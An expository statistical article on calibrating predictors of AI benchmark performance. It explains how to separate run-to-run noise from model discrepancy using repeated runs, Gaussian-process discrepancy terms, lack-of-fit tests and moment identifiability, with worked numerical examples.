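# Separating run-to-run noise from model discrepancy when calibrating predictors of AI benchmark performance

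## The prediction problem and the three parts of a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. People who build, buy or regulate AI systems use the scores to compare AI models. Some researchers also fit a formula to the scores to predict results nobody has measured yet, such as those of a larger AI model or of an existing one on longer tasks. One such formula is a scaling curve, which relates performance to the computing power used in training. Another is the time-horizon curve of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each AI agent, relating its performance to the time a human expert needs for each task.

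Any such formula is called a predictor, and estimating its unknown constants from observed scores is called calibration. (Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" in a separate sense, for the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.) A calibrated predictor can still miss an observed score, either because chance raised or lowered the AI model's score on that set of attempts or because the formula has the wrong mathematical form.

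Suppose a predictor gives an AI model a 95% chance of completing a programming task, but the AI model passes only 16 of 20 runs, or 80%. The 15-point gap could be due to chance, or the predictor could be wrong about this task.

If the curve's 95% is right, 16 or fewer passes in 20 should occur about 1.6% of the time. This is evidence against the curve, but it isn't conclusive, because an analyst who checks 100 tasks of this kind should expect one or two results this bad by luck alone, and those are the results people notice. Four passes in five runs is also 80%, but four or fewer would occur 23% of the time, so that result would be unremarkable. Luck and a wrong curve can also both contribute. If the AI model's long-run rate on the task is 90%, the curve is five points too high, and 16 or fewer passes in 20 still has a probability of about 13%.

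Guessing wrong is harmful in either direction. If the long-run rate really is 95% and the analyst treats the miss as a defect of the curve, the analyst will lower the prediction for this task and probably for similar tasks too. About 19 of the next 20 runs will then pass, and the correction will have introduced an error. Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, describe this as over-fitting, where the fitted formula explains the noise as well as the signal and usually predicts new data poorly.

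Now suppose the long-run rate is 80% and the analyst attributes the miss to luck. More data will narrow the error bars around the wrong curve without correcting it, as O'Hagan (2015) showed in *Inverting an Imperfect Model* with a toy machine that turns effort into work. The model is a straight line through the origin whose true slope is 0.65, but friction pulls the real output below the line as effort rises. O'Hagan fitted the line as if it were correct. With 11 observations, the estimated slope was 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029; with 91 observations, it was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The estimate hardly changed while its standard deviation more than halved, so the true slope went from three standard deviations away to more than six.

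### The equation

A cell is one AI model on one task with a fixed prompt, tools and sampling settings. A run is a single attempt within a cell. A cell's true success rate, ζ, is the average score it would get over unlimited runs.

The setup belongs in the definition because changing it changes the true success rate. For example, an evaluator might try to reduce noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into an AI model's choice of words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the lower temperature is itself the object of study. In Miller's example of a true/false question, a model that answers correctly 60% of the time at normal temperature would always answer correctly at temperature zero, and one that answers correctly 40% of the time would never do so. This removes the noise, but the evaluator is then measuring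 a different cell. Even temperature zero with a fixed random seed does not always give identical results, according to earlier repeated trials cited in *ReasonBENCH* (2025).

Write y_ij for the score of run j in cell i. Then

y_ij = f(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_ij, with Var(ε_ij) = r(x_i).

The symbol x_i is the predictor's input for cell i, such as the task's length in human working time or the AI model's training compute. The parameters θ are the constants that calibration estimates; for a logistic curve, these are its midpoint and steepness. The predicted success rate is f(x_i, θ). The discrepancy δ(x_i) is the true success rate ζ(x_i) minus the predicted rate at the best parameter values. The run-to-run noise ε_ij averages zero over unlimited runs and has variance r(x_i).

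The "best" parameter values need a definition because a formula of the wrong shape has no correct ones. *Calibration of Inexact Computer Models with Heteroscedastic Errors* (Sung, Barber and Walker, 2019) defines the best value, θ*, as the one that minimises the average squared difference between ζ(x) and f(x, θ) over a stated distribution of inputs. If the mix of tasks changes, θ* may change, and the discrepancy with it.

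In the example, suppose the true success rate is 90% and the parameters are already at their best values. Then f is 0.95 and δ is −0.05. A passing run scores 1, so its noise is +0.10, and a failing run scores 0, so its noise is −0.90. Over 16 passes and four failures, the noise averages −0.10. The evaluator sees only the sum of δ and this average, −0.15. Adjusting θ makes the parts even harder to separate, because a flexible enough δ can correct the predictions from almost any θ.

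Repeated runs help an analyst separate the terms because the terms behave differently when the evaluator repeats a run. The *Discussion* in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, gives the equation for repeated observations. It treats the discrepancy as one random function over all the inputs, and the errors of repeated observations at one input as independent draws. Twenty runs in a cell therefore share one value of δ, but each run has its own value of ε.

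Statistical work on AI evaluation usually divides a score into two parts. Miller writes the score on a question as a mean plus zero-mean noise, or ζ + ε in the notation above. Calibration further splits the mean into the part the predictor accounts for and the part it misses.

The equation describes particular cells, so it leaves out one more kind of uncertainty that affects benchmark averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates "prediction noise", the scatter between answers to the same question, from "data noise", which comes from having drawn these questions and not others. An AI model that gets half of a large pool of questions right, and always answers a given question the same way, has no prediction noise, but its score on 100 questions from the pool will still have a standard deviation of five questions. Further runs on the same tasks don't reduce this task-sampling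 variance. It matters when a benchmark average is used as a measure of general ability, so NIST, the US standards institute, estimates accuracy on a benchmark and "generalized accuracy" separately.

### Why the noise depends on the task

In a cell with true success rate p, each run either passes or fails. With probability p, a run scores 1, which is 1 − p above the average. With probability 1 − p, it scores 0, which is p below the average. The average squared deviation is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

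At p = 0.5 the variance is 0.25. At p = 0.95 it is 0.0475, less than a fifth as much. Tasks near the edge of an AI model's ability are thus far noisier than tasks it nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Statisticians call noise of this sort, whose variance changes with the input, heteroscedastic. (Where graders give partial credit between 0 and 1, p(1 − p) is an upper limit on the variance.)

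Averaging R independent runs divides the variance by R. To bring the standard deviation of a cell's average down to five percentage points, an evaluator needs 100 runs at p = 0.5 but only 19 at p = 0.95. If a single server fault spoils six runs, their failures are not independent, and averaging reduces the variance by less than a factor of R.

Unlike in most laboratory measurements, the size of the noise in pass/fail scores depends on the quantity in dispute, the pass rate. In the earlier example of 16 passes in 20, an analyst who trusts the curve computes the variance at p = 0.95, gets a standard error of 4.9 points for the average, and finds the result 3.1 standard errors below the prediction. An analyst who trusts the data computes the variance at p = 0.80, gets a standard error of 8.9 points, and finds a gap of 1.7 standard errors. From the same data, the first analyst sees a serious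 miss and the second a mild one. A discrepancy shifts the average and also changes the scatter around it, so an analyst who takes the variance from the curve carries any error in the curve into the noise estimate.

### Gaussian processes

The discrepancy is an unknown function, and an analyst has to assume something about it before using data from one task to draw conclusions about another. Analysts usually model it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function sets the centre of that distribution. A kernel, a formula applied to each pair of inputs, sets how strongly the function's values at those inputs vary together.

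A common kernel is the squared exponential, k(x, x′) = s² exp(−γ(x − x′)²), where s is the typical size of the discrepancy and γ controls how fast the correlation falls as x and x′ move apart. Suppose x is the number of doublings of task length from one hour, s = 0.10, γ = 0.25 and the mean is zero. Before seeing any data, the analyst expects the predictor to be off by about ten points in either direction. The discrepancies of a one-hour and a two-hour task have a correlation of 0.78, which drops to 0.02 for a one-hour and a 16-hour task.

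Suppose the analyst learns that the discrepancy at one hour is exactly −0.15. The best guess for the discrepancy at two hours moves from zero to −0.12, and its standard deviation shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. The best guess and standard deviation for the 16-hour task barely change, because a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean far from the data. That mean is zero here, so the predictor is left uncorrected.

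In practice, analysts have only an average over R runs, so they never learn the discrepancy exactly. With θ held fixed, the process assigns a share s²/(s² + r/R) of the observed gap to discrepancy and the rest to noise. For example, suppose r = 0.16, the variance at a success rate of 80%. After 20 runs, a gap of −0.15 gives an estimated discrepancy of −0.083 for the one-hour task and −0.065 for the two-hour task. For the one-hour task, the same gap gives −0.036 after five runs and −0.139 after 200. Using the wrong r makes the split wrong, and the error spreads to neighbouring tasks through the kernel.

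*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) gives two reasons for the popularity of Gaussian processes: they produce smooth functions when the kernel is smooth, and they require relatively little computation. Smoothness is an assumption about the world. If an AI model fails abruptly once a task exceeds its memory, a smooth kernel will spread the drop in performance over tasks on both sides of that limit.

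### From radiation releases to benchmarks

The framework comes from the study of physical simulators. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, studied computer codes that predict a real system but need inputs nobody knows exactly. For example, a simulator of atmospheric pollution needs the place and size of the release and the wind speed (mogp-emulator, *Definition of Term*). Users would adjust such inputs until the output matched the observations, then predict as though the adjusted values were certain. Statisticians had been fitting parameters by least squares for decades, as Sung and Tuo recount in *A review on computer model calibration*. Kennedy and O'Hagan kept the remaining uncertainty about the inputs in the predictions and added a correction, modeled as a Gaussian process, for the error that remained even at the best-fitting values. They tried the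 method on data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk and on a simulated nuclear accident.

Their definition of the leftover error suits benchmarks well. They measure it against the true mean value of the real process, because the process may vary at random (uq4covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* reproduces the passage). For a benchmark cell, that mean is the true success rate. Their version also multiplied f by an unknown factor ρ, which most later researchers set to 1. In the standard form, the noise has constant variance. Sung and colleagues let the variance depend on the input, as r(x), because the scatter in their repeated measurements of growing plants changed over three weeks.

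Calibration is easier in several ways when the data are benchmark scores rather than field measurements. The predictor is usually a short formula that a computer evaluates instantly, so the analyst can skip the second Gaussian process that Kennedy and O'Hagan needed to approximate slow code. Data are also plentiful. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* works with 63 timings of a falling wiffle ball, three at each of 21 heights, whereas Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, collected 15,840 runs from 16 AI models on 99 programming problems, using two prompts and five runs for each combination of model, problem and prompt. Repeated runs are also easier to keep independent. Wang points out that people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts before a second attempt, while an AI model can produce independent answers to the same question as often as the evaluator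 likes.

A success rate cannot exceed 1, but adding a Gaussian process with the ten-point spread used above to a prediction of 0.95 implies a probability of about 31% that the true success rate is greater than 1. Analysts can avoid this by adding the discrepancy on the log-odds scale and converting back, though this makes the equation less transparent.

The inputs are a harder problem. In a spot-welding study that mogp-emulator describes, the researchers made ten welds at each of 12 combinations of load, current and sheet thickness. Those settings specify a weld fairly well, but task length specifies a programming problem much less well. Two tasks that each take a human expert an hour can have quite different true success rates for the same AI model, yet a discrepancy that depends only on length must be the same for both. The analyst must then describe the tasks more fully or give each task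 its own deviation; otherwise the noise term will wrongly include stable differences between tasks.

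## Theory: what repeated runs can and cannot identify

### Scatter and average within a cell

Suppose an evaluator runs cell i R times and gets scores with average ȳ_i. The sample variance of the scores is

s_i² = Σ_j (y_ij − ȳ_i)² / (R − 1).

All runs in a cell share f and δ, so subtracting the cell average from one run's score leaves only ε_ij − ε̄_i, that run's noise minus the average noise. The sample variance s_i² therefore estimates r(x_i), and dividing by R − 1 instead of R makes the estimate correct on average. No predictor enters the calculation, so two analysts with different scaling curves will get the same s_i². NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified*, a page in its statistics handbook, explains that in regression generally, the estimate from replicates is good whether or not the model describes the process completely.

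For pass/fail runs with an observed pass rate p̂, the formula reduces to s² = R p̂(1 − p̂)/(R − 1). In the earlier example of 16 passes in 20 runs, dividing by R − 1 instead of R raises the standard error of the average from 8.9 points to 9.2.

The average ȳ_i estimates the true success rate ζ(x_i), with variance r(x_i)/R. With enough runs, an analyst can estimate both ζ and r for the cell as precisely as desired, but cannot determine how ζ divides into f and δ. In the earlier example, the true success rate was 90% and the prediction was 95%, so the discrepancy was −0.05. Parameters that predict 85% would give a discrepancy of +0.05. Both combinations give the same probability to every possible sequence of passes and failures, so no number of runs can distinguish them. Sung and colleagues write θ as a subscript on the discrepancy to show that it depends on θ. To choose between the combinations,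 an analyst needs something from outside the cell, such as the definition of θ* or an assumption about the shape of δ.

### The noise-corrected residual

Repeated runs can, however, measure how far a given set of predictions is from the truth. Suppose the analyst fixes the predictions f_i before seeing the scores, and let g_i = ζ(x_i) − f_i be the gap. (At the best-fit parameters the gap is the discrepancy. At any other values it also includes the effect of the wrong parameters.) The residual is e_i = ȳ_i − f_i = g_i + ε̄_i, and its expected square is

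E[e_i²] = g_i² + 2g_i E[ε̄_i] + E[ε̄_i²] = g_i² + r(x_i)/R.

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero. A squared residual thus overstates the squared gap by r/R on average, even if the predictor is perfect. Subtracting the estimate of r/R removes the bias:

D_i = e_i² − s_i²/R, or for pass/fail runs D_i = (p̂_i − f_i)² − p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)/(R − 1).

D_i also equals the average of (y_ij − f_i)(y_ik − f_i) over all pairs of different runs j and k in the cell. Two runs share the gap but not the noise, so the noise averages out of the product, leaving g_i². With only one run there are no pairs, so the formula is undefined.

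Weather forecasters arrived at the same correction, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) borrows it to check whether a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. For each group of n cases with the same stated probability, the paper takes the squared difference between that probability and the observed frequency p̂, then subtracts p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1). The paper shows that with B groups, the number of samples needed is proportional to √B with the correction and to B without it. This is because the uncorrected biases add up across groups, whereas the errors that remain after correction partly cancel.

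Groups of this kind cannot replace repeated runs of the same task, because errors on different tasks can cancel out, even when the tasks are of similar length. If the prediction is too high for half of a group and too low for the other half, the group as a whole can look perfectly predicted. Kumar and colleagues construct a case where the grouped error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

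### A worked example

Suppose a predictor predicts the success rates in the first column below for five tasks, and the evaluator observes the rates in the second. The last two columns give the estimated noise in each squared residual, p̂(1 − p̂)/(R − 1), for two values of R, the number of runs. Entries are rounded.

| Predicted | Observed | Squared residual | Noise, 20 runs | Noise, 80 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
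| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.0225 | 0.0084 | 0.0020 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.0084 | 0.0020 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0130 | 0.0031 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0099 | 0.0024 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.0047 | 0.0011 |
| Total | | 0.0300 | 0.0445 | 0.0107 |

With 20 runs per task, noise alone would produce a total of about 0.0445, more than the 0.030 observed, so the corrected total is −0.0145. An unbiased estimate of a small sum of squared gaps is sometimes negative, even though the sum itself can't be. These data therefore provide no evidence of an average discrepancy.

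That conclusion is weak. If the predictor is exactly right, each D_i has variance 2r²/(R(R − 1)), and the corrected total has a standard deviation of about 0.025. The five gaps would need a root-mean-square size of about ten points for the expected total to reach two standard deviations, so smaller discrepancies would often go unnoticed.

Now suppose the evaluator had seen the same rates over 80 runs per task. The corrected total is 0.0193, about three times the standard deviation it would have under a perfect predictor. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a root-mean-square discrepancy of about 6 points. This estimate is rough, with a range of about three to eight points within one standard error. It also averages over very uneven errors. The first task contributes 0.0205, more than the whole total, because the other four sum to slightly below zero. The predictor appears to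 be badly off on the first task, while any error on the other four is too small to detect.

Adding tasks also lowers the threshold, as the √B result suggests. With 100 tasks in the same proportions and 20 runs of each, it falls from ten points to about five.

### The lack-of-fit test

The classical test of a regression model compares the same two quantities by dividing one by the other. Statistics textbooks call the scatter among replicates "pure error", because no formula that gives one prediction per input could remove it. NIST sets out the test for m cells, n runs in total (n_i of them in cell i) and p fitted parameters:

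σ̂_r² = Σ_i Σ_j (y_ij − ȳ_i)² / (n − m)

σ̂_m² = Σ_i n_i (ȳ_i − f_i)² / (m − p)

If the model is correct, σ̂_m² and σ̂_r² both estimate the noise variance, so their ratio L = σ̂_m²/σ̂_r² should be near 1. If the model has the wrong form, only σ̂_m² tends to grow. When the noise is normal with the same variance everywhere, L follows an F distribution under a correct model, so the analyst can look up the ratio that chance would exceed 5% of the time. Fitting pulls the curve towards the noise and shrinks the residuals, which the divisor m − p corrects for. With only two tasks, a two-parameter curve can pass exactly through both averages, leaving no residuals with which to test the model.

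The five predictions above were fixed in advance, so p = 0. With 20 runs per task, L = 0.030/0.0445 = 0.67. With 80 runs it is 2.8, above the 5% cut-off of about 2.24.

Pass/fail cells break the assumption of equal variance, and this distorts the test most when the number of runs also differs between tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a true success rate of 50% and half have 95%, and the predictor is exactly right. The evaluator runs the harder tasks five times each and the easier ones 50 times, perhaps because they finish sooner. The numerator weights all cells equally and averages 0.149. The denominator weights each cell by its number of runs minus one, so the easier tasks dominate it and it averages 0.063. L then centres on about 2.4, and with enough tasks the test will nearly always reject a perfect predictor. If the evaluator had given the extra runs to the harder tasks instead, L would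 centre on about 0.6 and the test would miss real defects.

Equal numbers of runs return the ratio's centre to 1 but do not correct its spread. In Zhou's data, about 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs, so a minority of tasks can account for most of the noise. In an extreme case where 20 of 100 tasks contribute all the noise in equal shares, the numerator is effectively an average of 20 random terms instead of 100, so it varies more than the F distribution allows. A test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate would then reject a correct predictor about 20% of the time, even if the noise variance were known accurately. Krishnamoorthy, Lu and Mathew, in *A Parametric Bootstrap Approach for ANOVA with Unequal Variances*, report that some commonly used tests for the related problem of comparing group averages also have highly inflated false-positive rates.

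The natural fix is to divide each squared residual by that cell's own estimated variance. Akritas and Papadatos (2004) showed in *Heteroscedastic one-way ANOVA and lack-of-fit tests* that the usual kind of large-sample approximation works for such a weighted statistic only if the number of replicates per group grows fast enough relative to the number of groups. With pass/fail data, an AI model with a true success rate of 95% passes all five of five runs 77% of the time, which gives an estimated variance of zero and leaves the weighted statistic undefined. An analyst can pool information across tasks to estimate r(x) more reliably, or use an unweighted statistic, such as the one Akritas and Papadatos developed for small groups.

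To test whether the predictor is exactly right, the analyst can also take the variances from the predictor, because if it is exactly right, its success rates imply the correct variances. In the five-task example with 20 runs, dividing by the observed variances and summing gives 3.6, a value that chance would exceed about 60% of the time. Dividing by the variances the predictor implies gives 11.0, which chance would exceed only about 5% of the time. (Both figures use the chi-squared approximation, which is crude when the expected number of failures on a task is one.) Nearly all of the difference comes from the first task, which repeats the earlier case of 16 passes in 20 against a prediction of 95%. So 20 runs provide some evidence against this predictor, but they are too few to measure its average error, and the analyst still needs the variance from the runs for that measurement.

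### One run per task

All of this requires at least two runs in a cell. Evaluators often have many tasks but only one run of each, and the large number of tasks does not make up for the lack of repeats.

Running each task once can identify only the mean success rate among tasks with the same input, however many tasks there are. Suppose the AI model's true success rate p varies with mean μ across such a group, for example all the one-hour tasks in a benchmark. If the evaluator draws a task at random and runs it once, the model passes with probability μ and fails with probability 1 − μ. For independently drawn tasks, any particular sequence with k passes in n tasks therefore has probability μ^k (1 − μ)^(n−k). This probability depends on the distribution of success rates only through its mean, so every distribution with that mean gives the same probabilities for the data.

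If half of the single runs pass, the AI model might have a 50% chance on every task, in which case all the variation is run-to-run noise. It might instead always pass half of the tasks and always fail the rest, with no noise at all. *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) gives the general pattern in one line: an equal mix of success rates q₁ and q₂ is indistinguishable from an equal mix of q₁ + ε and q₂ − ε. In terms of variance,

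μ(1 − μ) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The first term on the right is the average noise and the second is the spread in task difficulty. Single runs determine only their sum. Wang has one answer per question for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, so the plot for that benchmark shows only the total noise. The plot for the mathematics benchmark MATH500, where Wang has several answers per question, also shows the part that comes from the choice of questions.

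A single run per task is still enough to check a predictor on average. If it predicts a 60% success rate on one-hour tasks and an AI model passes 250 of 500 such tasks, the prediction is too high on average for tasks of that length. But the analyst can't tell whether it is ten points too high on every task or wrong by different amounts on different tasks.

### Two runs, and more

A second run of each task separates the two terms. The probability that both runs pass is E[p²], and the probability that they disagree is 2E[p(1 − p)], so half the disagreement rate estimates the average noise variance. Suppose an AI model passes both runs on 45% of tasks, fails both on 45% and gets mixed results on 10%. The noise variance is then 0.05. The overall pass rate is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25, and the spread in difficulty accounts for the other 0.20.

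Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, illustrate the opposite case. If many coins are each flipped twice and the four possible results are equally common, almost all of the coins must be nearly fair. They applied the idea to Norwegian records of dog litters to see whether p, the probability that a puppy is male, varies between litters. The estimated average of p was 0.497 and that of p² was 0.249, close to the 0.247 expected if p were the same for every litter. They could not distinguish the distribution of p from one in which every litter has p = 0.5.

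With R runs per task, the analyst can identify the first R moments of the success rate p, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^R. For each k up to R, the fraction of all sets of k runs on the same task in which every run passes is an unbiased estimate of E[p^k]. The runs provide no other information about the distribution of p, because the probability of each number of passes is the average of a degree-R polynomial in p. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that statisticians have often regarded the distribution of success rates as unidentifiable for this reason.

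If the predictor gives every task in the group the rate f, the mean squared discrepancy is E[p²] − 2fE[p] + f². This depends only on the first two moments of p, so two runs per task are enough to identify it, provided there are many tasks. Zhou tested this on real data by using two runs on half of the problems to estimate the spread in difficulty as a share of the total variance. The estimates differed from reference values on the other half by 0.10 to 0.11 on average, compared with 0.08 when both halves used all five runs.

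More runs are necessary to learn how the error is distributed. Suppose a predictor gives 50% for every task in a group. In one case, half the tasks have a true rate of 30% and half have 70%, so the predictor is off by 20 points on every task. In another, the predictor is exactly right on 84% of tasks, and the AI model always fails 8% and always passes 8%. The root-mean-square gap is 20 points in both cases. The first three moments of the true rates also agree, so three runs per task cannot distinguish the cases, however many tasks there are. With four runs per task, the expected results differ slightly, with the AI model passing all four on 12.4% of tasks in the first case and 13.3% in the second.

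Tian and colleagues proved that with t runs per task, every method of estimating the distribution of success rates has a worst-case expected error greater than 1/(4t), even with unlimited tasks. Error here is the average distance probability has to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. For five runs, the bound is five percentage points. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, trace the problem to Frederic Lord's work in the 1960s on psychological tests in which each person answers only a few questions. They show that maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution that makes the data most probable, achieves an error of order 1/t when t is small relative to the logarithm of the number of tasks. Using the observed pass rates gives an error of order 1/√t. But many distributions can tie for the best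 fit, so the detailed shape of the one the software returns is weak evidence of the true shape.

### Errors that all runs share

These results assume that the runs in a cell are independent. According to mogp-emulator's *Structured Forms for Model Discrepancy*, analysts almost always make this assumption about replicates. Suppose instead that something shifts every run in a cell by the same amount u_i, such as a slow server during the evaluation or a faulty test in the task's scoring script. Then

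y_ij = f(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + u_i + ε_ij.

Subtracting the cell average removes the shared error u_i along with f and δ, so u_i does not affect s_i². It remains in the residual, which becomes g_i + u_i + ε̄_i, and the expected value of the corrected square D_i becomes (g_i + u_i)². If u_i has mean zero and variance τ² across cells and is unrelated to the gap, D_i averages g_i² + τ². The correction removes only the noise that differs between runs, so the analyst counts the shared error as discrepancy.

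For example, suppose the true gap is −5 points and a slow server lowers the success rate by another 10 points throughout the evaluation. As the number of runs grows, the estimated gap will approach −15 points and its standard error will shrink. If the fault affects many tasks of similar length, it will also look like a smooth discrepancy, which a Gaussian process fits well.

Even weak dependence between runs can inflate D_i substantially. If every pair of runs in a cell has correlation ρ, the scatter within the cell underestimates the run variance r, and the variance of the average exceeds r/R. Together, these errors inflate D_i by exactly ρr, whatever the number of runs. At a success rate of 50%, where r = 0.25, a correlation of 0.04 makes a perfect predictor appear to have a root-mean-square discrepancy of ten percentage points.

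Whether u_i is an error depends on how the cell is defined. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt wording as a source of variation but calculates the variance for a fixed temperature and AI model, so their main effects are constants and drop out of the formula. Similarly, repeated runs with the same prompt do not reveal that prompt's effect. An analyst can leave this effect in ζ when predicting scores under that exact prompt, but it is a shared error if the goal is to predict scores under any reasonable prompt.

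To measure a shared error, the evaluator has to vary its cause. The evaluator can run each task in several batches on different days, then average the products of residuals only over pairs of runs from different batches. This removes errors confined to a single batch. Zhou sent all five runs of a problem in the same batch job and acknowledges that the study's checks could not detect dependence that was constant across runs. A faulty scoring script gives the same wrong verdict every day, so running batches on different days would not expose it. Finding it requires inspecting the task or scoring the answers in another way.

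## Theory: why the discrepancy and the fitted parameters compete

With enough repeated runs, an analyst knows a task's true success rate but still has to divide it between the predictor and the discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan's Gaussian-process prior makes this possible by letting the analyst calculate how probable the observed scores are under any parameter values and favour the values that make those scores most probable.

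### The likelihood and the predictions

Take n cells, where cell i has R_i runs with average score ȳ_i. Let ȳ be the list of averages and f(θ) the list of predictions. If the discrepancy has mean zero and kernel k, and the noise is normal and independent between runs, the residuals follow a joint normal distribution:

ȳ − f(θ) ~ N(0, V), with V = K + diag(r(x_i)/R_i).

The matrix K has entries K_ij = k(x_i, x_j) and describes the errors that similar tasks share. The diagonal matrix adds each cell's own noise. The log-likelihood is

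log L = −½ log|V| − ½ (ȳ − f(θ))ᵀ V⁻¹ (ȳ − f(θ)) − (n/2) log 2π.

The second term is low when the residuals are improbable under V. The first term falls as V grows, so an analyst cannot keep improving the fit by assuming larger discrepancies. A Bayesian analyst multiplies L by priors for θ and the kernel's constants, then samples from the result.

For a new input x, let k(x) be the list of kernel values between x and the tested inputs. Given θ, the predicted success rate and its variance are

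m(x) = f(x, θ) + k(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (ȳ − f(θ)),

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ V⁻¹ k(x).

The mean is the predictor's output plus a correction learned from the residuals. For a single cell, the correction is the gap multiplied by s²/(s² + r/R), as before. To predict the average of R new runs, the analyst adds r(x)/R to the variance. θ is also uncertain, so the full method averages over its plausible values.

Sung and Tuo give these formulas for one observation per input and constant noise; here r(x_i)/R_i replaces the constant. Working with averages loses no information about θ when the noise is normal with known variances. According to Gu (2022), in *RobustCalibration*, it can also make the computation up to 1,000 times faster with ten repeats per input.

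If the kernel's correlation falls off very quickly, K is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, and the discrepancy looks just like noise when each cell has one run. Repeated runs supply r, which separates the discrepancy from the noise, but δ and θ still compete.

### One line, many explanations

*General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models* (Overstall and McGree, 2022) uses a straight-line predictor, f(x, θ) = θx, for inputs between 0 and 1, where the true function is ζ(x) = 4x + x sin(5x). Raising θ by c adds cx to the prediction, and subtracting cx from the discrepancy cancels the change exactly. These outputs are not success rates, but the algebra is the same.

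| Slope θ | δ at x = 0.5 | δ at x = 1 | Root-mean-square δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.041 | 0.495 |
| 3.565 | 0.517 | −0.524 | 0.372 |
| 4 | 0.299 | −0.959 | 0.449 |
| 5 | −0.201 | −1.959 | 0.908 |

In every row, θx + δ(x) equals the truth at every x, including 2.299 at x = 0.5 and 3.041 at x = 1. The example has no noise, so it corresponds to unlimited runs on unlimited tasks. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, make the general point that θ and δ remain undetermined even for someone who knows the true process and the predictor completely.

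The Gaussian-process prior breaks the tie by making some discrepancy curves more probable than others, but a more probable curve is not always a smaller one. The kernel from the first section has s = 0.10 and a correlation of 0.78 between one-hour and two-hour tasks. An analyst using this kernel, with unlimited runs of one task of each length, might have to choose between two parameter values. The first leaves gaps of +10 points on both tasks, and the second leaves gaps of +4 and −4 points. The second value's mean squared gap is less than a sixth of the first's, but the first value's likelihood is 17% higher. This is because the kernel assumes that neighbouring tasks have similar discrepancies, which makes the larger shared error more plausible than the smaller errors of opposite sign.

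Tuo and Wu studied how the estimate of θ behaves as data accumulate, using a simplified version of the method with no noise, a fixed kernel and maximum likelihood estimation. The estimate converges to the value that minimises a norm of the discrepancy. The kernel determines this norm, which gives more weight to rapid wiggles than to slow drifts. The limit therefore depends on the kernel, and it is generally not the value with the smallest average squared error. Sung and Tuo report that later work reached a similar result with noisy data.

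The likelihood often barely distinguishes between parameter values. Gu and Wang (2017), in *Scaled Gaussian Stochastic Process for Computer Model Calibration and Prediction*, simulated 200 observations from a process with mean zero and compared two constant predictors, θ = 0 (correct) and θ = 1 (wrong). When the observations were independent, the log-likelihood was higher for the correct value by about 100 on average. When they were strongly correlated, the difference was 0.93, slightly less than the 1 expected from two independent observations, because a smooth discrepancy could easily have shifted all 200 observations together.

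### Why the predictions can still be sound

Kennedy and O'Hagan warned against treating calibrated values as estimates of true physical values. Their method was more successful at prediction, for a theoretical reason. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* proves that the predicted mean converges to the true process as the tested inputs fill the region of interest. Without noise, this holds for every θ in the allowed range. In the straight-line example, an analyst who chose a slope of 5 would need a discrepancy of −x + x sin(5x), which a Gaussian process can learn about as easily as x sin(5x). The paper also proves convergence with noisy data if the analyst chooses a suitable amount of smoothing.

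The theorem gives a reason to favour Kennedy and O'Hagan's choice of θ, because its bound on the prediction error is proportional to the norm that their estimate minimises in the limit. A good θ lowers the bound by a constant factor but does not make the error shrink at a faster rate.

The condition that the inputs fill the region is hard to meet with benchmarks. Repeating runs of one-hour and 16-hour tasks, however many times, adds no data at the lengths in between. The proofs also assume that the truth is a sufficiently smooth function of the inputs, which is doubtful if task length is the only input.

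Gu and Wang give an example of good predictions with poor parameter estimates. They fitted a constant, θ, to 50 observations of a function of four inputs, with a Gaussian process for the discrepancy. The best constant is about 2.24, but when they fixed the discrepancy variance at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the estimates of θ were 3.1, 4.6, 8.0 and 16. The mean squared error on 1,000 held-out points never exceeded 0.0006 when the predictions included the discrepancy term, but rose from 1.5 to 186 when they used the constant alone. Checking only the combined predictions would therefore not have revealed that the estimate of θ mostly reflected the assumed variance.

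### Defining θ by squared distance

The most direct remedy is to decide what θ means before estimating it. Tuo and Wu aim for θ*, the best-fit value defined earlier. In the straight-line example,

θ* = ∫₀¹ x ζ(x) dx / ∫₀¹ x² dx = 3.565.

The corresponding method, L2 calibration, first estimates the true process by smoothing the scores, without using the predictor, and then finds the θ that brings the predictor closest to the smoothed curve. *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (Tuo and Wu, 2015) shows that this estimate converges to θ*, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n for n observations.

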